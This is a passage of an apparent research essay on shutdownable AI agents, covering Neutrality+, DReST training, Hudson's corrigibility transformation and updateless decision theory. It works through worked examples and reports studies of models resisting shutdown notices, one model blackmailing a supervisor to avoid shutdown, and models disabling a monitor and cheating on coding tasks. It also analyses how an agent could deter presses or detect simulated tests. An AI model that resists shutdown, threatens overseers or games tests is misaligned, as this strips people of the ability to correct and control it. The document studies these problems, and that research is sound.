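Each policy leads to some mixture of trajectories, so an agent that chooses policies can apply Neutrality+ directly. In the example where the agent deterred presses by always fighting, though it always lost, resisting beat accepting by 94 to 70. Running was worth 100, an accepted shutdown 0 and a lost fight −20. Under Neutrality+, accepting scores 100 + 0 = 100 and resisting scores 100 − 20 = 80, so the agent accepts. It has no interest in making presses rarer, and the overseers don't have to predict its policy or reward it.

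But Neutrality+ doesn't remove every motive for a threat. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs still cares what it gets while running, and a policy of resisting can win concessions. Suppose the hospital, hoping to avoid a fight, gives resisters extra access worth 30 whenever they are running. Resisting now scores 130 − 20 = 110.

The arranged presses from the previous section can also pass the test. The agent there moved presses from full deliveries to short ones, which raised the number of full deliveries from 35 to 50 among the 70 branches where it kept running. If a full delivery is worth 100 and a short one 50, the average value of running rises from 75 to about 85.7, and the value of a shutdown doesn't change. If *u*(X | *l*) is an ordinary conditional average, an agent following Neutrality+ will arrange the presses unless the interference lowers its scores by more than 10.7 in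 total. This calculation applies the formula and isn't in Thornley's work, but it suggests that an agent can ignore how likely each length is and still choose which branches get which length.

A weaker rule, called Neutrality, requires the agent to choose X over Y only if X is better given some length and at least as good given every other length. If arranging the presses makes the shutdown branches even slightly worse, this rule no longer requires the agent to arrange them, but it doesn't forbid it either.

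Thornley's design also relies on a kind of policy choice, resolute choice, which lets an agent keep the gaps in its preferences without losing out over a series of trades. Some philosophers think resolute choice is irrational because it lets past events affect what one prefers now. Thornley replies that for an engineer it matters only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

### Training an agent to randomise

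Ordinary training gives an agent no reason to choose at random, because if it can always tell which state it is in, some deterministic policy will maximize its reward. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times in *mini-episodes*. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a trajectory length, but it can't remember its earlier choices.

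The test environments are small grids in which the agent collects coins before a time limit. Stepping on a certain square delays shutdown. In mini-episode *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*.

Here *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m*, the most the agent could collect in a life of that length, makes the best short life and the best long life equally rewarding before the discount. If the best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short life and 4 in a long life, collecting either one earns 1.

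An example with two mini-episodes and λ = 0.9 shows why the best policy randomises. If the agent plays well, it earns 1 in the first mini-episode. In the second, it earns about 0.949 if it repeats its first length and about 1.054 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the longer length gets about 1.949 in total, while one that tosses a fair coin each time gets about 2.001 on average. Switching every time would earn about 2.054, but the agent can't do this deliberately because it doesn't know which mini-episode it is in. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises expected reward over a series chooses each length equally often and does as well as possible within each.

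### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues had trained simple agents one grid at a time. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour would carry over to new grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of them a rotation or reflection of a training grid. They compared two training algorithms, PPO and A2C, using both DReST and an ordinary reward for coins with each.

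They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses equally between two. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. These are the test results in the later text:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
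| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79% of the time would have an entropy of 0.75, so these agents did not choose evenly in every grid. Their higher usefulness was surprising. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that randomising kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

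The later text also describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written tasks, such as drafting a policy memo. Each task offered a better and a worse result for both the default running time and an extended one. On 500 new tasks of the same form, Qwen's average probability of choosing extra time fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both nearly always chose the better result for the length they picked.

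Another 500 tasks, including the mayor's speech, gave the models a choice they hadn't trained on. The models could make a later shutdown more likely, which always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Tasks where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
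| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The first column of results matters more if a model samples its actions, though the second looks like a near-complete success. A Qwen model that samples would still pay in about three out of ten cases, and under Neutrality it should never pay.

The researchers also ran controls to see whether the models had merely learned to avoid anything that affected shutdown. Qwen mostly had not, since it favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score for each length and was nearly indifferent when it made no difference. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown would have improved the work at every length. In an earlier experiment, the task descriptions given to a smaller Llama model included an explicit option to influence a human overseer to keep it running. Training reduced how often the model influenced the overseer from 91% to 47%.

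These tasks give the chance of shutdown for each option, and nobody in them responds to the model's policy. They test whether a model will give something up to run longer, but not whether it would threaten overseers to get concessions or arrange which branches end in shutdown.

### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that agents trained in this way give up too much. He compares them to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of life and ignores that it could make a longer life more likely.

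In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. If the best short life collects 1 coin and the best long life collects *n*, the neutral agent averages (1 + *n*)/2 and loses (*n* − 1)/2 compared with always pressing. The loss grows without limit as *n* increases, but it is always less than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

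An agent at work wouldn't usually choose at random like this. Nearly every option leaves some chance of each length, so the agent would follow Neutrality+ and choose predictably. Thorstad's objection still applies. Suppose the mayor's speech would score 90 after a late shutdown, or 89 if the agent had spent time making a late shutdown more likely. After an early shutdown, the scores are still 4 and 3. Spending that time would raise the expected score from 38.4 to 63.2, but the agent refuses because 4 + 90 is more than 3 + 89.

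Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and the later text leaves a test of usefulness in the ordinary sense to future work. The loss matters less when someone else can extend the agent's run. If the mayor's staff can see that the speech needs more time, they can leave the agent running, and it will use the time well. The loss is greatest when only the agent knows that more time would help. Because Thorstad has doubts about the shutdown problem itself, he questions whether developers need a remedy that involves such a large loss.

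*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) adds that Thornley's approach treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose somebody has told the agent to stop, and the command has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent can use its last moments to save its records, worth 5 if it stops, or to prepare for further work, worth 6 if it carries on. Under Neutrality+, the agent compares 5 with 6 without weighting them by probability, so it prepares for further work.

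### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own design first lets the agent refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without giving anything up. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent an update. The design also rewards each act by what it would have achieved under the original goal if the agent had refused every update, whether or not the agent actually refuses. A small bonus for accepting updates breaks the tie between accepting and refusing.

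Suppose an agent gets 100 for reaching a target, but its direct route crosses a square that triggers a shutdown request 30% of the time. A detour costing 1 would let it disable the request. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

| Act | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 70 | 101 |
| Disable the request, then refuse | 99 | 99 |
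| Disable the request, then accept | 99 | 100 |

The agent takes the direct route and stops if asked. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance until somebody requests an update, which would avoid much of Thorstad's objection. The proof covers only updates that arrive through designated channels. It also requires that the original goal not include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that interfering with the channels leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

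In a gridworld like this one, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, and agents trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead. They still cheated in 92% of cases, as the original goal encouraged them to. Since the transformed goal was only in the prompt, this experiment mainly tests whether models will follow such a goal when told to, and doesn't test whether training would instil one.

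The claim about performance also assumes that two agents who take the same action get the same results, whatever their goals. This assumption fails when overseers read an agent's goal and treat the agent accordingly. Hudson expects this to favour agents with the transformed goal, because people will probably cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction.

Policy choice threatens a different part of the design, the requirement that the agent be myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its present act. Hudson thinks networks may learn myopia by default. But suppose the agent chose a policy for its total reward, and another reward of 100 would follow if it were still running. Accepting shutdown on the direct route would then be worth 101 + 0.7 × 100 = 171, and refusing would be worth 100 + 100 = 200. The agent would refuse, because a bonus of 1 is far too small to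 make up the difference.

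## Whether the agent would keep to its policy when the button is pressed

When a shutdown request arrives, the overseers have already released the agent, and nothing it does now can change that. In the release example, the agent now gets 0 from complying and 80 from resisting. An agent that planned to fight every request, in order to make requests rarer, has the opposite incentive. The request it hoped to deter has come anyway, and it now gets −20 from fighting and 0 from giving in. In both cases, the benefits that gave the agent reason to adopt its policy occur in branches it knows it is not in.

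An agent that reconsiders when the button is pressed will abandon its plan, whether it had planned to accept shutdown or to fight it. Overseers therefore can't simply hope that agents keep to their policies, because the bargain over release and deterrence both depend on agents doing so.

### Plans the agent will have no reason to carry out

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the difficulty in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can tell what they intend and pays in the morning, so they keep the money whether or not they drink. By the afternoon they will have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that someone who foresees this can't form the intention, however much they want the money.

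Overseers who release an agent because it now intends to comply are making a similar offer. If Kavka is right, an agent that chooses act by act can't form that intention. It may sincerely wish it were going to comply, but it can foresee that it will resist when the time comes.

Philosophers call an agent *sophisticated* if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them. In the release example, a sophisticated agent expects to resist, so it settles for a 0.6 chance of release and a policy worth 56.4. A *resolute* agent, in Edward McClennen's term, keeps to the accepting policy, which is worth 63. Sylvester Kollin notes in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) that McClennen's idea has more than one reading. Resoluteness can mean an ability to bind oneself internally, or that the past plan still counts as a reason when the time comes to act. An agent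 that has bound itself complies because it can't do otherwise, so it might resist if something undid the binding.

Sophisticated agents always carry out their plans, but Dai objected that, before Omega tosses the coin, such an agent would, if it could, rewrite itself into one that pays. Soto calls a decision theory stable only if its followers act as resolute versions of themselves would. Kollin replied that this comes close to assuming that resoluteness is right.

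David Gauthier defended a related idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people it expects to keep theirs, even when it could gain by cheating. If others can usually recognise such an agent, they will cooperate with it and avoid the cheats, so it ends up better off. Gauthier inferred that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it, which is the step Kavka's puzzle challenges.

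Gauthier later narrowed his claim, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if, when the time comes, doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This supports keeping many promises but not carrying out threats that have failed. For shutdown, that is close to what overseers would want. Suppose they release only agents that would accept shutdown, and the agent has achieved 40 before the request comes. It complies, because it then keeps the 40, and without its accepting policy it would not have been released and would have had nothing. The deterring agent gives in, because fighting would leave it with −20, and without its policy of fighting it would have had 0.

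The test works less well when screening is poor. Resisting after achieving 40 is worth 86, so if a resister's chance of release is *x*, an agent without the accepting policy could have expected 86*x* in this branch. The agent then complies only if *x* is below about 0.47 (40/86). If it has achieved nothing when the request comes, complying leaves it no better off than if the overseers had never released it, so the test gives it no reason to comply.

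### Can a losing act be rational?

An agent can do better by keeping to a policy even when nobody has Omega's powers. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. She loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs her 25. To keep to the better policy, she has to hide a low card and lose 25 cents that she could have kept by showing it, even though the policy only benefits her when she draws a high card.

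An updateless agent also has no reason to rewrite itself before the button is pressed. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch a proof of this in *Understanding Trust* for agents that choose whole policies. Any policy that includes rewriting oneself has the same outward effect as a policy of behaving in the new way from the start, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself if only its outward behaviour affects its utility. The proof applies equally to policies that accept shutdown and policies that resist it. It doesn't cover cases where overseers punish an agent for how it reasons.

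If an agent chooses each response separately, predicting that it will keep to its policy requires a further assumption about how it expects to respond on other occasions. Demski and colleagues imagine asking such an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. Likewise, an agent that expects to resist one of two shutdown requests may see no point in accepting the other, even if accepting both would earn it the most.

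The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the whole approach in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer almost always predicts correctly who will pay, and the victim will never face such a choice again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse receive fewer demands. Schwarz answers that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Similarly, once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer choose a branch without a press.

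One reader of Schwarz's essay replied that the victim might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, much as Soares and Fallenstein had suggested. Schwarz said he was sure he was the real version of himself and could do nothing to become hypothetical.

Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. In the deterrence example, agents that fight do better on average from the start of deployment, but among agents whose button is pressed, those that give in do better. He accepts that an engineer building an agent for lifetime success should care about the average from the start of deployment. But he prefers to judge a decision theory by how well it does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

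The engineer could also change what the agent wants. Schwarz suggests that someone with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay, and that CDT then recommends refusing. With the figures used here, a CDT agent would need to value defiance at more than 20 to fight a shutdown it can't prevent, and value keeping its word at more than 80 to accept one it could successfully resist.

DiGiovanni argues that if a policy is best ex ante but sometimes worse ex post, a CDT agent can still follow it by committing itself beforehand. The other act is then no longer available, so keeping the commitment doesn't conflict with CDT. A reader objected that this amounts to saying that successful agents will behave as theories like FDT recommend. DiGiovanni replied that an agent benefits from being the kind that others treat well after observing it, but that this doesn't extend to cases where the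 agent had no chance to influence anyone. On his account, an agent that could bind itself while overseers were inspecting it would have a reason to do so, but one that first considers the matter when the shutdown request arrives would not.

### The standpoint from which the agent chooses

Even an agent that keeps to its policy must have chosen it from some standpoint, and UDT doesn't specify which. Combining the earlier examples shows why this matters. Suppose the agent loses every fight. Overseers release an accepter with probability 0.9 and a resister with probability 0.6. After releasing the agent, they press the button with probability 0.3 if it is an accepter and 0.05 if it is a resister.

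| Standpoint | Accept | Resist | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before overseers decide on release | 63 | 56.4 | Accept |
| At the start of deployment | 70 | 94 | Resist |
| Just before the request, once overseers have decided to press | 0 | −20 | Accept |

The agent has the same goal in every row, but it counts fewer possibilities in the later ones. At the start of deployment, it no longer counts the chance that overseers would have refused to release it. By the last row, it also no longer counts the button presses that its policy would have prevented. If the agent usually succeeded when it resisted shutdown, and overseers pressed the button equally often whether an agent would accept or resist, the first two rows would have the same figures. Resisting would be worth 80 in the last row, so the agent would accept shutdown from the first standpoint only.

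An agent could end up with the middle standpoint naturally. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin use "time 0" for the state of knowledge from which an agent decides to become updateless. If an agent chooses act by act until its release and makes itself updateless a week later, its time 0 falls in the middle row. It will resist shutdown from then on, though it would have accepted shutdown had it become updateless a month earlier.

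Moving the standpoint back as far as possible also causes problems. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. FDT therefore tells him to have the child, even though he exists whatever he chooses. By the same reasoning, an agent might accept shutdown if developers built it only because its predecessor, which ran the same procedure, had accepted shutdown, but it would resist if they had built it because its predecessor resisted.

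### When the agent can compute which branch is real

Soto uses the trillionth digit of pi as the coin in Omega's game. Before calculating the digit, an agent may reasonably give even and odd a probability of one half each. Afterwards, it knows that one of the two branches was never possible, whereas an ordinary coin toss could have gone either way.

Suppose the hospital will ask its agent to shut down if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the overseers will instead run a simulation in which they tell the agent that the digit is odd and ask it to stop. If it complies there, they will give the real agent extra access worth 100. Running is worth 100 without the access, and resisting a real request is worth 80. Judged before anyone calculates the digit, the policies are worth:

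- Always comply: ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100
- Always resist: ½ × 80 + ½ × 100 = 90
- Calculate the digit, then comply only if it is even: ½ × 80 + ½ × 200 = 140

The last policy is best because the agent knows it is in the simulation when it hears that the digit is odd but calculates that it is even. It can comply there for the reward and still resist every real request.

To make complying worthwhile, the overseers have to reward only agents whose answer doesn't depend on the digit. They could change the result of the calculation inside the simulation and see whether the answer changes, study the agent's code, or choose a digit that the agent can't calculate in time. They don't need to keep the agent from knowing the digit. If an agent that calculates has a chance *d* of getting the access, its policy is worth 90 + 50*d*, so always complying is best only if *d* is below 0.2, which means the overseers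 must catch more than four in five such agents.

Ignoring a fact can also make the agent do worse. Always complying is worth only 10 more than always resisting here, so the agent should refuse the bargain if it would lose more than 10 by ignoring the fact. A late digit of pi doesn't matter in a stockroom, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. But if the fact is whether an interrupted backup will destroy the hospital's records, an agent that ignores it when asked to stop could do a lot of damage. The overseers would also need a way to decide which facts a piece of reasoning depends on, and nobody has a general account of that.

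Soto sees a basic trade-off between learning, which helps an agent act well, and keeping its actions independent of what it learns, which lets it cooperate with its counterfactual selves. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide in advance which actions should depend on which information, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. The agent also cannot learn everything first and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

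A reader proposed that agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent would keep a bargain that depended on a coin toss but break one that depended on a digit of pi. The reader accepted this because bargains like the second seem rare. Soto replied that similar situations may be common when agents negotiate, and that some agents might gain by not following the rule.

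### Priors that go out of date

Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation. A real agent will sometimes think of possibilities that its prior left out. Macé and colleagues call an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps its old plan anyway. An *open-minded* agent instead asks what prior it should have had at time 0 if it had thought of the new possibility, and follows the plan that is best by that prior.

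The paper illustrates this with a game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and swerves if her policy is never to swerve. She adopts that policy, since she loses nothing by it against such a driver. Then the other driver keeps going, and it occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and never swerve whatever she does. She would lose 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving, so she swerves if she now thinks she should have given crazy drivers a probability above one tenth at the outset. If she thinks that probability should have been lower, she drives on, even though the other car is still coming.

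The deterrence case has the same structure. Suppose the stockroom agent planned to resist without ever considering that its overseers might have irrevocably committed to pressing the button for every fault, and now they have pressed it. On the earlier figures, resisting is worth 94 − 30*x* and accepting is worth 70, where *x* is the probability of such a commitment. An open-minded agent accepts shutdown if it decides that *x* should have been above 0.8 from the start, while a closed-minded agent still resists.

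Open-mindedness can also lead an agent to stop accepting shutdown. The agent in the release example might realise after its release that commercial pressure could have led the overseers to release every agent. If it should have given this probability *y*, a resister's chance of release was 0.6 + 0.3*y*, and resisting was the better policy if *y* is above about 0.23.

Others can exploit an open-minded agent by bringing possibilities to its attention. An ordinary driver who knows how Alice thinks can keep going just to make her consider crazy drivers. Overseers who have made no commitment could likewise press the button to make the agent wonder whether they had. Macé and colleagues also define a version that ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would leave the agent open to such exploitation, but they think this version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. A reader objected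 that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied, in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, that the agent loses no expected value when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) questions whether an agent should keep even a well-understood prior forever. In one example, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because of a single coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. Under UDT, the agent should keep paying indefinitely. Demski expects many people who would happily pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth.

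A broad prior adds to the problem because it gives some probability to many strange worlds. Demski imagines one in which lizards reward agents for updating in the ordinary way. In the release example, accepting is better by only 6.6. If the agent's prior gave a one in a hundred chance to a world whose inhabitants rewarded resisters with 700, the agent would resist in the hospital because of that reward, even after years of evidence that it was in a different world.

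Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning as a possible remedy. The agent judges policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually takes every observation into account. Suppose the stockroom agent uses its beliefs from six months ago. If the overseers released it four months ago, those beliefs date from before its release, and with the figures in the table it accepts shutdown. If they released it a year ago, the beliefs date from after its release, and it resists.

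Demski doesn't fully endorse the rule. An agent that updates even slowly may have a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. He replies that updatelessness is best only for an agent that trusts its prior, and an agent with a broad prior can often see that it shouldn't trust it. He adds that people aren't certain what their own priors are. If they gave an AI two candidates for the human prior, they would want it to find out which was right rather than keep averaging the two.

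### Whether the agent's goal counts other branches

Soto compares ordinary updating to a change in the utility function. Before the coin lands, the agent cares about both outcomes, and afterwards it cares about only one. UDT prevents this change, but only for an agent whose goal already covered both branches. An agent that wants full shelves in every possible hospital, weighted by its prior, has a reason to make a sacrifice in one for the others, but an agent that wants only the shelves in front of it to be full has no such reason once it knows which branch it is in. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves, and an agent could find this as demanding as some people find ordinary utilitarianism.

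An agent may also care only partly about other branches. Let *c* be the weight it gives them when the button is pressed, as a fraction of their weight in its prior. For UDT *c* is 1, and for an agent that cares only about its own branch it is 0. In the earlier example where overseers offered wider access and predicted the agent's policy with 90% accuracy, accepting shutdown gained the agent 28 in other branches and lost it 24 in the pressed one. The agent therefore keeps to its accepting policy only if 28*c* is more than 24, so *c* must be above about 0.86.

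In the deterrence example, the policy of fighting gains 25 in the branches where overseers would have pressed the button for a minor fault. In the branches where they press it anyway, fighting loses 20, and these have a probability of 0.05, so the expected loss is 1. The agent keeps fighting as long as *c* is above 0.04.

With these figures, an agent that cared half as much about other branches as UDT requires would break its bargain with the overseers but still carry out its threat. Soto thinks it unlikely that most very capable AI systems will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness, so intermediate cases like this one matter. This difference comes from the stakes, not from anything inherent in accepting or resisting shutdown. If a lost fight were worth −300, fighting would lose the agent 15 in the pressed branches, and it would give in unless *c* was above 0.6.

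## What tests of present AI systems show about this reasoning

People could measure how much weight a real AI system gives to other branches, but nobody seems to have done so with shutdown at stake. Some researchers have studied how language models respond when a shutdown notice interrupts their work. Others have asked models what they would do in Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. No published result shows that a current system chooses a whole policy for shutdown.

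### Interrupting a task with a shutdown notice

Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen language models maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, each model was shown a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

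Telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025, after Schlatter's group had released early results. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. By this strict measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. It complied in 84% when they warned it beforehand that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply. When they then told it that shutdown mattered more than the maths and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped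 and replaced by a newer model. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each.

All three models also complied every time when the request came after they had finished the maths. A model that cared about the task and not about its own survival would behave this way. Schlatter's group agrees that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, though some of the group's clear instructions did not completely stop the resistance. But an instruction can outweigh a reason to resist without removing it, so a model that complies when told that shutdown has priority might resist again in a task without that instruction.

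Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. He doesn't think this is much evidence that future models would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, because the maths test was a single task, it involved no serious harm, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. He adds that the remaining resistance was largely from Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading seems too favourable for o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in nearly every run until they were told not to.

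Even if a model resisted shutdown every time, the test would show very little about policy choice. The instructions changed what the model had reason to do after the notice, but nobody treated it better or worse in another branch because of its policy. The sensitivity was therefore zero, and it made no difference whether the model chose policies or single acts. The DReST experiments have the same limitation.

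Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) that looks closer to the deterrence case but does not test policy choice. Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat could have prevented that shutdown, so an agent choosing act by act would also have had a reason to make it. To test policy choice, researchers would need to see whether a model carried out its threat after the threat had failed.

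### Answers to Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about decisions that somebody has predicted or that a near copy is also making. Some ask what a given decision theory would recommend, and others ask what the model itself would do where CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) disagree. Models that understood the theories better tended to give more EDT answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Letting a model use more computation to answer raised both its understanding and its agreement with EDT.

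The current version of the test, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of them have objectively correct answers and 130 concern attitudes. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gets 98%. So at least one leading model can work out what the theories recommend, but it is still an open question which theory, if any, guides its conduct.

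The EDT answers don't settle this, because FDT recommends the same answer on most of the questions. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly considered FDT or a related theory such as UDT. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose the FDT answer in 10. These choices fit FDT better than EDT or CDT. But Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so it relied on the model's own view. It also warns that the model may have answered as it did partly because it recognised a test.

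Even consistent agreement with FDT on these questions wouldn't show that a model is updateless. In Newcomb's problem, a UDT agent and an EDT agent that updates in the ordinary way both take only the opaque box. They choose differently in counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker, which are much more like a shutdown request, but the dataset has only a few such cases. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of another Anthropic model, one of the dataset's makers said that they tentatively planned to add questions that measure updatelessness separately. Emery Cooper listed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and updateless theories and ordinary EDT give different answers on only two of them.

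### Whether stated attitudes match choices

According to the same review, Opus 4.7 gives mostly EDT answers but denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 answers out of 100. Such attitudes can change with training. In the same work, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory after reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning may generally push models towards CDT, because it often favours actions that cause high reward.

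An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that seven leading models would all leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem. Its author then reduced the million to $1,001, and two of the models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. The author took switching as a sign that a model hadn't been reasoning from principle. But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as DeepSeek assumed:

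- Leave the thousand: 0.99 × 1,001 = $990.99
- Take both boxes: 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001 = $1,010.01

An FDT agent would therefore switch too, unless the predictor was right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same figures and still left the thousand, which none of CDT, EDT or FDT recommends at that accuracy. A model can evidently give FDT's answer to the famous version of the problem without following the calculation behind it. Similarly, jacktlab's *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results from 2025 in which models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to leave the thousand, though the two problems have much the same structure.

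The most careful evidence about choices comes from Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they gave a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs when the score was 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

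The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the total for both players, as Soares would expect of FDT agents. But an EDT agent would also cooperate here, and it would collect its reward in the branch where it cooperates. No model in the experiment has to give something up for a counterfactual self. Some of the cooperation also had little to do with the score. Three models cooperated to some extent when Kundu and colleagues told them only that the score was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were random noise.

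Choices in a short game may not carry over to longer tasks. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), all five models tested gave donation advice that matched their measured preferences. But those preferences had no significant effect on performance in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps.

### An experiment that would vary the other branch

Researchers could combine the shutdown notice with the method of Kundu and colleagues, changing one number at a time. This design and its predictions use the earlier stockroom figures and don't come from any of these studies. A model would manage a simulated stockroom, and every run would reach a point where the staff have asked it to stop, complying is worth 0 to its task, and resisting is worth 80.

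The runs would differ only in an earlier passage of the prompt, which would describe how the overseers had decided whether to give the model wider access, worth 50 if no shutdown request came. In some runs the overseers would have ignored their prediction of the model's policy, and in others they would have followed it closely. If the probability of a request is 0.3, a UDT agent complies once the decision's sensitivity to the prediction exceeds about 0.69. CDT and ordinary EDT agents resist in every run, so the experiment would distinguish UDT from both, which makes it more informative than Newcomb's problem.

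A model might comply more often just because the prompt describes attentive or generous overseers. To rule this out, researchers could add the earlier deterrence case, where the model always loses a fight. They would vary the probability, stated in the prompt, that the overseers press the button if they predict the model will resist. In this case, a UDT agent should resist when that probability is below 0.25.

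| What the model learns about its overseers | CDT or ordinary EDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|
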